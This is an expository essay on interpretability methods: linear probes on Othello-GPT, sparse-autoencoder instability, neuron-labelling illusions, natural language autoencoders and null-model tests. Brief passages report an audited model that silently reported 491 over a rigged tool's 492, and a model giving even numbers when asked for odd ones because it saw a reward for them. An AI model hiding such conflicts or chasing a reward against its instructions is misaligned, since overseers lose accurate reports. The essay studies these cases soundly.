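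Li and colleagues' measurements were correct, and Nanda and colleagues say that the two results do not contradict each other. The network does represent the colours non-linearly. But it would be a mistake to conclude that it represents the board non-linearly, because that assumes that the network, like a human spectator, represents the board as black and white discs. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

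Both groups also showed that the network uses what their probes detected. They edited its activations to flip a disc and compared the moves it then predicted with the legal moves on the altered board. Without an edit, the predictions contained 2.72 errors on average. The method of Li and colleagues, which adjusts the activations step by step until the non-linear probe's output matches the new board, reduced this to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues just added the "mine" or "yours" direction and got 0.10. These scores are too close to show which labels the network itself uses. Some of the attention heads provide better evidence, because they attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

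In the blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda counted the result as a predictive success for the linear representation hypothesis, the view that networks represent features as directions. The network had looked like a counterexample but turned out to contain a linear code. I would give this less weight if the new labels had only raised the probe's accuracy, because a supporter of the hypothesis can always answer a failed linear probe by proposing other labels. But the new labels also yielded the prediction that adding one direction would flip a disc, which could have proved false.

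Whether a representation counts as linear depends partly on which quantity the observer treats as natural. Nanda and colleagues imagine finding a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly, but it linearly represents the square of the distance, which is the quantity used in the law of gravitation.

### Other sizes and other seeds

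Training an SAE requires no labels, and some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. To see whether SAEs find such a set, they compared eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, whose dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents.

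The first method in "Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" was to move latents from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a smaller one. Some latents improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing like it. Other latents made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, and these worked only as replacements for existing latents.

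A large dictionary has the opposite problem. One of its latents can combine several simpler concepts, as in the blue square example. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the latent directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents, to see whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that seemed to stand for scientists, famous people, Germany, electricity, space, and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

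Training a second SAE on the first one's directions shows that many latents can be divided, though perhaps not that the parts are more basic. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in those directions, and an SAE can only describe them as sparse sums. The comparison between SAEs of different sizes is stronger evidence that no dictionary is canonical. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

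The dictionary also depends on the random numbers the SAE starts with, which are set by a value called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They paired up the latents and counted a pair as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents on the small language model Pythia 160M, and 30% on the larger Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 latents. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of an average dictionary appeared in no other run.

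Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings, so they weren't just noise. One responded to words such as "the" in legal text, and a description of it predicted its activity well, but its partner in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be treated as a list of the features the model uses.

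A much larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), has since tempered this finding. It trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds and checked how often each latent from one run had a close match in the others. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. About half of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents are active less often.

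The share of stable latents depended on the kind of SAE:

| Kind of SAE | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Agreement between seeds rules out an accident of training, but not an error that every run shares. In the table, ReLU SAEs had the most repeatable latents but explained the least variance. They are also the ones that could not isolate the inner clusters in Hindupur and colleagues' experiment. Retraining with another seed would not have helped, because every ReLU latent has a flat boundary whatever the seed.

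### Why no instrument is free of theory

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that no method can avoid adding assumptions of its own. They use Andrews's term, the Theory-Free Ideal, for the hope that a better tool could. Their argument relies on a machine learning result that, without labels, a method can't in general recover the separate factors behind some data unless it starts with an assumption about them.

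At each position in a text, a layer of GPT-2 Small produces 768 numbers, which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct by combining 16,384 latents at different strengths. Countless combinations match the numbers exactly, just as 7 is both 3 + 4 and 5 + 2, and the latents' directions can also be chosen in different ways. The data don't determine which combination to use, so the SAE selects one by preferring sparsity, meaning combinations that use few latents.

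Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that human theory would enter at the interpretation stage even if the measurement were neutral, because explanations are for people, who can follow some concepts more easily than others. They warn that researchers who think they have no theoretical commitments are especially likely to have the wrong ones.

Their argument shows that every instrument needs some assumption, but not that every finding is an artefact of one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude that before inferring any mechanism, researchers should ask how much of their interpretation depends on how they measured, and should treat the choice of measurement as part of the evidence. They number this principle 0 because their other five principles depend on it. The advice is sound, but some dependence on the instrument is unavoidable,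 so we also need a way to tell when it undermines a finding.

A reasonable test of an instrument is whether it can return a result that contradicts its own assumption. The linear probe passes this test. It can find only linear codes, but its accuracy is low when the chosen labels have no linear code. This happened with Othello-GPT. Researchers could see from the low accuracy that something was wrong, but not whether the fault lay with the assumption of linearity or with the labels. Nanda and colleagues found the answer by changing the labels.

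SAEs do worse on this test. A high reconstruction error can be a warning, as it was when *k* was too small for the larger clusters. But an SAE can reconstruct a curve well with many short-range latents, and it returns a dictionary of sparse directions for any network, even one with random weights. Hindupur and colleagues knew that the ReLU SAE had missed the inner clusters only because they had made the clusters themselves. Nobody has a list of a real language model's concepts to check an SAE against.

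The assumptions built into an SAE can therefore undermine one claim but not another. An SAE provides little evidence that a model's features are sparse and linear, because it could hardly have produced any other result. But if a researcher uses the SAE only to choose a latent, and predicts that removing it will stop the model answering "Paris", an experiment can show that the prediction is wrong.

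*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version holds that directions are the best description of every concept, and the weaker one that this is true of only some concepts. The review supports the weaker version with the success of linear probes, SAEs, and steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. All three methods look for directions. Probes and steering can visibly fail, so their successes are some evidence, but none of the three can show how much of the network is not linear. Evidence that doesn't depend on these methods would help. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) tries to provide it by arguing from the architecture that if the parts of a model communicate through linear operations, the model has to use directions whose meaning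 stays the same across contexts.

### Three checks

The most direct check is to vary the instrument. Someone who claims that a layer has a direction for "France" can look for it with a linear probe, a non-linear probe, and SAEs of different kinds and sizes. Agreement counts for more when the instruments have different weaknesses. A ReLU and a JumpReLU SAE both depend on flat boundaries, so it would be better to pair one of them with a TopK SAE. For probes, the labels should vary too. A researcher who tried only "black" and "white" on Othello-GPT would have missed the simplest description of what the network does.

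It is also worth varying the seed and reporting how often the latent in question reappears. If the "France" latent turns up in one run out of ten, an explanation that treats it as part of the model's mechanism is doubtful, however sensible the latent looks. This check is still needed after more training, since in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting about 8% of latents were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

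Hu and colleagues recommend treating the unit of analysis as a hypothesis. Williams and colleagues call the idea that networks are made of features a core working assumption of the field, but researchers don't agree on what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four meanings of the word: a neuron, a direction, an entry in an SAE's dictionary and a component of a circuit. Researchers still disagree about neurons versus directions. A method that works at one of these levels will produce results at that level, which makes it easy to assume that the network is organised at that level too.

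Hu and colleagues suggest looking at the neighbouring levels. They cite a neuroscience finding that researchers could still read what task an animal was doing from a population of brain cells after excluding every cell that responded selectively to the task. Anyone studying only the selective cells would have missed this. For head A, the equivalent would be checking whether the country is still readable from the other heads when head A is left out, and whether the whole head matters or only one direction in its output.

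Sometimes the check leads to a different unit. Gerasimov and colleagues found that although their unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, the latents from different runs spanned much the same region of the activation space. Each SAE had apparently divided that region differently. To see whether this could happen, they built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Here the plane is a better unit than any direction in it. They do not claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

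## From activations to words

Whichever unit a researcher chooses, its activation is a number that is high on some texts and low on others. To use the unit in an explanation, someone has to give it a label in words, such as "France". Researchers usually run a large collection of texts through the network, take the ten or twenty on which the unit is most active, look for something they have in common, and write a phrase for it.

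The phrase is a guess based on an unrepresentative sample. Ten texts out of two hundred thousand show only the extreme of the unit's range, and they come from whichever collection the researcher used.

### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found how misleading this sample can be when they labelled neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event. In the top sentences from novels, characters took things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set of examples, taken alone, would have suggested a clear but different label.

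To see how common this was, they looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Some sets were the top sentences for one of 25 neurons, some were the top sentences for a random direction, and some were random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences. They also found one in 82% of the sets from random directions, though nobody had any reason to think those directions were meaningful. Across four collections, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

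The geometry of BERT's activations explains much of this. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the ten sentences farthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region, so a different group of neighbours ranks highest in each. The annotators also contributed, since some found patterns nearly three times as often as others.

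Some meanings were consistent across the collections. In 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues checked, the word became steadily more or less common in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose. Chance would produce far fewer such pairs. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one particular next word are less prone to the illusion, and reports that the top prompts for each neuron it studied came from at least two kinds of text. But two is a low minimum, and the paper examined these neurons only near their maximum activation.

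### Scoring a label

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the process. They used GPT-4 to write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and scored each label by simulation. GPT-4 uses the label to predict the neuron's activation at each token of some texts, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection scoring, which is simpler, a language model uses the label to pick out, from a mixed batch of texts, those on which the unit should be active.

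Two numbers summarise the result of a detection test. Precision is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the unit, and recall is the share of texts activating the unit that fit the label. In an invented example, a latent labelled "France" is active on 300 of 1,000 test texts.

| Label (invented example) | Texts that fit the label | Of these, texts that activate the latent | Precision | Recall |
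|---|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | 50 | 45 | 90% | 15% |
| "European countries" | 320 | 288 | 90% | 96% |

The label "France" has high precision and low recall. The latent is active on nearly every text about France, but also on 255 others, most of them about other countries such as Italy and Spain. If texts about France produce the strongest activations, the top ten texts will all mention France and the label will look perfect. Measuring precision alone would not reveal the mistake either, because it is 90% for both labels. The mistake matters to the claim about head A, because a latent that is equally active for France and Italy cannot make the model answer "Paris" rather than "Rome".

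### How accurate GPT-4's labels were

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured the precision and recall of 300 of GPT-4's labels. They drew these at random from the top 0.6% of labels, those with a simulation score of at least 0.8. For precision, they used GPT-3.5 to list words that fit each label and put them into sentences. For recall, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the label.

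Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's labels did capture something about their neurons. But even these labels were often wrong in simple ways. A neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday". Labels with higher simulation scores were no more accurate, although all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, a range too narrow to show much of a relationship.

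The simulation score missed these errors because it used only ten texts per neuron, the five that activated it most and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If one text in a hundred contains "2001", five random texts have about a 5% chance of including it. The other 95% of the time, the faulty label can get a perfect score.

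Huang and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether the labels identify neurons that the network uses, for instance when it completes "The capital of Canada is". They swapped larger and larger shares of the neurons, starting with those that GPT-4 had most confidently linked to the concept. Except on numbers, this worked about as well as starting with random neurons. Starting with neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words worked much better. That method had the advantage of using the test inputs to choose its neurons, but its success suggests that useful neurons existed and that the labels did not identify them. Swapping a single neuron was never enough to change an answer.

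Some labels were too vague to test properly. One was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark counts. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to".

Researchers now often label SAE latents instead of neurons, which partly answers the objection that a single neuron is too small a unit. But a person or model still has to read the texts that activate each latent most strongly, and scores still need a baseline, because even latents from a network with random weights can score well. The larger changes are explainers that read activations directly and agents that carry out their own interventions.

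### Names that carry a theory

A label can describe texts accurately and still imply too much about the model. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for using what he called wishful mnemonics, names that credit part of a program with an ability nobody has shown it to have. Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* lists UNDERSTAND, GOAL and BELIEVE as examples. Naming a routine UNDERSTAND doesn't make the program understand anything. The programmers McDermott criticised had written the routines they named. Interpretability researchers name parts that nobody designed, so they have less to check a name against.

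Suppose a latent is most active on texts about lying, and a researcher calls it the "deception feature". Deceiving someone requires believing that something is false and intending the other person to believe it. The texts that activate the latent most are not evidence that the model has such a belief or intention. The latent might respond to stories about swindlers, or to any statement that contradicts an earlier one.

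Researchers at Anthropic faced this choice while auditing the company's model Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which the model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. A system that describes activations in prose referred to deception at the reported answer but not at the tokens before it. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed a discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A second method confirmed that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, which explains where the answer came from but not why the model did not mention the tool's result.

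Goedecke defends loaded names in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, pointing out that "belief" is hard to define for human brains too, and that people use the word because it helps to predict behaviour. Goedecke would trust a pattern in a network only if boosting or reducing it changes what the model does. By this standard, "deception feature" is a reasonable hypothesis, and more informative than "latent 4,127", because it implies predictions that can be tested. The latent should be active when the model asserts something it represents as false, but not when it makes an honest mistake or summarises a novel about a swindler. Reducing it should make the model more truthful. Until someone has tested these predictions, it is safer to call the latent by its number, or to say only that it is active on texts about lying.

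### When the explainer is a language model

The prose descriptions in that audit came from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, turns the paragraphs back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original, and the NLAs for Claude models recovered 60% to 80% of the variance. Another kind of explainer, the activation oracle, answers a researcher's questions about an activation.

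These explainers can add facts from their own training that are not in the activation. If one of them describes an activation from the France prompt as "about to name Paris", the activation may encode "Paris", or it may encode only "France" and the explainer may have supplied the capital.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether two earlier explainers read anything beyond the input. A common benchmark provides activations from a text about, say, the United States, and asks for a related fact such as the currency. They gave an ordinary language model the text and no activations. With Llama 3, this text-only model and the better of the two explainers both averaged 64%. With Ministral, the text-only model scored higher, at 68% to the explainer's 61%. High scores on this benchmark are therefore no evidence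 that an explainer reads anything beyond the input.

They then trained models on facts about invented people, which the explainers could not have learned. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the people's names, the better explainer gave the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3%, and when the names and facts were fantasy, both explainers scored zero on every question. They also reversed the test by training the explainers, but not the model under study, on the fantasy facts. The explainers gave "correct" answers 12% to 50% of the time, although the model had learned none of these facts. Each question had ten or fewer possible answers, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but even the guesses came from the explainers' own knowledge.

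*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence on the other side. It tested an oracle on 20 copies of a model, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle had never been trained on a fine-tuned model, and it was given activations from prompts that did not contain the word. It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It could not have inferred which word each copy was hiding from background knowledge. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar control, giving the same prompt to models with different secrets.

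These results are compatible. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on more varied tasks, which generally improved them. Also, a model whose outputs always hint at one word may represent that word more strongly than a model represents a fact about one of many invented people. An explainer can evidently read some information that is not in the input, but success with a secret word doesn't show that its other descriptions are accurate.

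The usual evidence that an NLA's text describes an activation correctly is that the activation can be reconstructed well from it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a text can identify an activation while describing it wrongly, as a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested this on a public NLA by changing one specific claim at a time. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims made a detectable difference to the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The reconstruction held up when the text was paraphrased but failed when the content words were removed, which suggests that it depends on the gist of the text.

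In small artificial settings, Dingeto also found that the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction relied on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes in their own NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. They found little sign of a code, because the reconstructions became only slightly worse.

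They did find many false claims about the input text. Claims about its theme were more reliable than claims about its details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In contrast, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that unsupported details increase even as the descriptions become more useful for predicting behaviour. Both findings concern claims that a reader can check against a text, which isn't possible for claims about what the model suspects or plans.

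Interventions can help test whether a description captures something the model is using. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, its NLA description mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", edited related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activations. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time. The edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, the model had been giving even numbers when asked for odd ones, because its instructions revealed a reward for even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often, and a random change to the activations had less effect. This is better evidence that the description had captured something the model was using,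 because the edit did not mention any particular answer.

### Agents that propose and test roles

A language model can also run experiments on a circuit and revise its explanation based on the results. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, HyVE, that does this. For each part of a circuit, HyVE observes the activations, proposes what the part does, writes code for an intervention to test the proposal, and tries again if the test refutes it.

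The agent was tested with four language models on 84 small circuits with 163 parts in total. The parts' correct roles were known because each circuit implements a short program. Using the best model for each measure, the agent chose the right category for 79% of parts and correctly described what 83% of whole circuits do. Its detailed descriptions of the parts were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. Language models graded the answers, and their grades agreed well with those of two people who did not know which model had produced each answer.

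The three stronger models almost always proposed roles that fitted their observations, but they had trouble testing those roles. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its code ran without error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 93% of its code to run but designed weaker tests. Without the testing stage, the share of circuits that Sonnet described correctly fell from 75% to 65%.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing a method. It described as many circuits correctly as HyVE did with the same model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four of the others, it never loaded the network and inferred the task from the examples. A correct description of what a circuit does is therefore poor evidence that anyone has tested how it works.

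Newer models will probably write better code, but they may still mistake correlation for causation. In one trial, models had to describe a natural circuit with ten parts that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B. Sonnet described eight parts correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had described the most small circuits correctly, got one part right and seven wrong, often because it treated a signal that only correlated with the answer as a cause.

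### A procedure for labelling

The following procedure guards against most of these errors. It uses the latent labelled "France" as its example.

1. Collect texts from several sources, and sample the whole range of the latent's activation as well as the top. Write the label from half of these texts and set the rest aside. Decide now what the label covers, including whether "Paris" and "French" count, and how active the latent must be to count as active.

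2. Test the label on the held-out texts. To measure precision, choose texts that fit the label without looking at the activations. To measure recall, choose texts that activate the latent, including those that do so only moderately. Report both figures for each source, since an average could hide a label that works only on Wikipedia.

3. Add near misses, texts that a slightly wrong label would also cover. For "France", these might mention Italy, French-speaking Quebec, or Paris in Texas. Random texts are too easy, because a latent for European countries will also be inactive on a recipe for soup.

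4. Give the label and the texts to at least two raters who do not know which texts activate the latent, and report how often they agree. If people are also proposing labels, mix in sets of top texts for random directions, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. A language model can act as a rater, provided that it sees only the label and the texts.

5. Predict what an intervention will do, then run it. If the latent carries the country to the later layers, patching in its value from the Italy prompt should move the answer towards "Rome", and doing the same to a random latent of similar strength should not. If the label passes the text tests but fails this one, write "active on mentions of France" and do not claim that the model uses the latent to find the capital.

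## Running the method where there is nothing to find

The last step of that labelling procedure compares the "France" latent with a random one, in case patching any latent would have changed the answer. A researcher can check a whole method in the same way by applying it to a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism in question, and seeing whether the method still produces an explanation. If it does, an equally good explanation of the real network is only weak evidence that the mechanism exists there.

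### A dead salmon and a random network

The best-known null model is the dead salmon that Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put in a brain scanner for *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then searched the scan for places where the signal was stronger during the photographs than between them. Of 8,064 voxels (the small blocks that make up a scan), 16 passed a threshold of p < 0.001, and several of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

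At that threshold, pure noise passes about one test in a thousand, so 8,064 tests should produce about eight false positives. Neighbouring voxels also share much of their noise, so false positives cluster and look like a brain region. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even at a far looser threshold. Every major software package offered such corrections. In a journal article of the same name, Bennett and colleagues found that only 193 of 260 relevant 2008 papers in *NeuroImage* had corrected their results. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had done so.

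In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar check on heatmaps called saliency maps by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that the maps could still look plausible. A random network has learned nothing about dogs, so if its heatmap outlines a dog in the picture, the outline must come from the picture and the method. The outline in the trained network's heatmap may come from them too.

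*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes a direct imitation of the salmon experiment. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT with random weights, then correlated many summary measures of its activations with whether each review was positive. Some of the correlations were significant, but a correction for the number of tests would probably remove them. In harder cases, a trained network shows an effect far larger than chance, but a random network shows one nearly as large. Such a correction won't help there, because the activations do carry the information, just not as a result of training.

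### Why twenty null networks are enough

The paper turns this comparison into a Monte Carlo test, meaning one that estimates a probability from random draws. The researcher chooses a score for how well an explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe, and makes *B* null networks. They apply the whole method to each one and calculate

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real score) / (*B* + 1).

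In an invented example, a probe reads the country from head A's output with 81% accuracy. The researcher makes 20 copies of the model with random weights, trains a new probe on each, and gets accuracies between 52% and 74%. None of these reaches 81%, so p = (1 + 0)/(20 + 1) = 1/21, or about 0.048. If one copy had scored 83%, p would have been 2/21, or about 0.095.

The extra 1 in the formula stands for the trained network. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be just one more draw, with a 1 in 21 chance of coming first. With 19 null networks the lowest possible p-value is exactly 0.05, so getting below it takes at least 20. With 100, the p-value could be as low as 0.0099, and it would still be just under 0.05 (5/101) if four null networks matched the trained one.

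The method has to include any searching the researcher did. If they probed twelve layers of the trained model and reported the best, they should also take the best of twelve layers from every null network. Otherwise they repeat the mistake with the salmon. They could instead test each layer separately and divide the threshold by twelve, but then they would need at least 239 null networks to have any chance of passing.

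The paper reports three probing experiments with 100 null networks each. The first used probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish any of them from probes on random copies. A random network still gives each word its own arbitrary but consistent pattern of activations, so a probe can learn that the pattern for "terrible" goes with bad reviews. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, however, so a more sensitive experiment might have found a difference.

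In the second experiment, the probes identified parts of speech, and they did better on BERT than on the random copies only in the middle layers. The paper cautions that the other layers also contain this information. Much of it is already present in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, and it remains after passing through random layers.

The third experiment tested whether Pythia 160M represents where places are. The null networks kept the trained embeddings and had random weights everywhere else. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%. Probes on the final layers of the trained model did clearly better, so the trained layers add something. But a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited those layers with location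 information that was largely in the embeddings already.

The gap was much wider for Othello-GPT, where Li and colleagues' non-linear probe made about fifteen times as many errors on a copy with random weights as on the trained network. The size of the gap is worth reporting along with the p-value, which shows only that some gap exists.

### Choosing the null

A good null model lacks the mechanism in question but keeps everything else that might produce a high score, so the choice of null depends on the claim being tested.

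| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the texts | Does the finding depend on training at all? |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | Also the trained representation of each token | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One reinitialised block (a layer's heads and neurons) | All the other trained weights | Does the finding depend on what this block learned? |
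| Rotated activations | The distances and angles between activations | Does the finding depend on individual neurons? |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | Would the method have fitted any labels? |
| Early checkpoint (a copy saved during training) | The architecture and the first part of training | Did the finding appear only later in training? |

A badly chosen null can make a test impossible to pass or far too easy. No linear probe can beat a null of rotated activations, because its weights can rotate to match and give exactly the same accuracy. Rotation suits a claim about a particular neuron, since it mixes that neuron with all the others. Shuffled labels would have been too easy for the film-review probes to beat, because shuffling destroys the connection between "terrible" and a bad review. A researcher who used only that null would have concluded that the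 probes had found something, without learning that a random network contains it too.

Early checkpoints are harder to interpret, because a network may acquire the mechanism sooner than expected. If a probe for the country works equally well on an early checkpoint, the finding may still be a product of training. The checkpoint would be more informative if the model could not yet name capitals.

Most of these nulls take little compute. Rotating activations, shuffling labels or reinitialising one block requires no retraining of the model and at most one more pass through it for each text. A null takes much more compute when the method being tested itself needs a lot of training, as an SAE does.

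### SAEs on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on several versions of each of a range of Pythia language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the ordinary trained model and another was the model before any training. In a third, they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A fourth was similar but kept the trained embeddings.

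They also built a control on which they expected any labelling method to fail. It used the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so even the word "France" had no consistent representation.

They sampled 100 latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each latent and then tested the label by fuzzing. In fuzzing, the model sees texts with some tokens marked and uses the label to judge whether the marked tokens are the ones that activated the latent. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

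On the largest of these models, the label scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and only the control was close to 0.5. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider for the smallest models. Reconstruction measures for the randomised models also tended to be closer to those for the trained model than to those for the control. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on ten times as much data for two of the models, which made little difference. On Pythia 1B, they also trained very small SAEs, which reconstructed the activations clearly worse but had similar label scores.

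The latents themselves were less alike. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent in layer 12 was most active on the word "trainers", whether it meant coaches, teaching equipment or running shoes. In the trained model, a latent in layer 8 responded to phrases about economic development. A label such as "the word 'trainers'" can be accurate and score highly without showing anything about what a network has learned.

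To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which is low when the latent responds to only one or two tokens. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model but stayed low in the randomised models. Latents that responded to many tokens tended to have poor labels in the randomised models, but some in the trained model had accurate ones. So the SAEs had picked up a difference between trained and random networks that was not visible in the average label score.

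Simple algebra partly explains why an SAE can work on a random network. Suppose the activations entering a layer are *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and the columns of *D* are the features' directions. If the layer multiplies *x* by a random matrix *W*, the result is *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions have changed but the sparse list *z* is the same, so an SAE can still look for it. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but when Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network with a non-linear step, SAEs could describe the output more sparsely than the input at the same accuracy. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure in language or create some of their own.

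Their result shows that a high average label score can't be taken as evidence of learned features. It doesn't show that trained networks have no features, just as the salmon study didn't show that living brains don't respond to photographs. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs learn nothing more from trained transformers than from random ones. The paper was earlier titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title more precisely identifies the metrics as the problem.

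Some earlier results were also more favourable to SAEs. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues in which label scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones. They also cite work from 2024 in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that language is a special case because many of its concepts are rare, and this rarity correlates with meaning. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

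### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Their null model therefore tests whether a high score depends on what the SAE itself has learned.

They began with artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. Each data point combined about 20 of 3,200 possible features in a space of 100 dimensions. To match this, each SAE had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time. They tested TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of inputs) and Matryoshka SAEs (which train nested dictionaries of different sizes).

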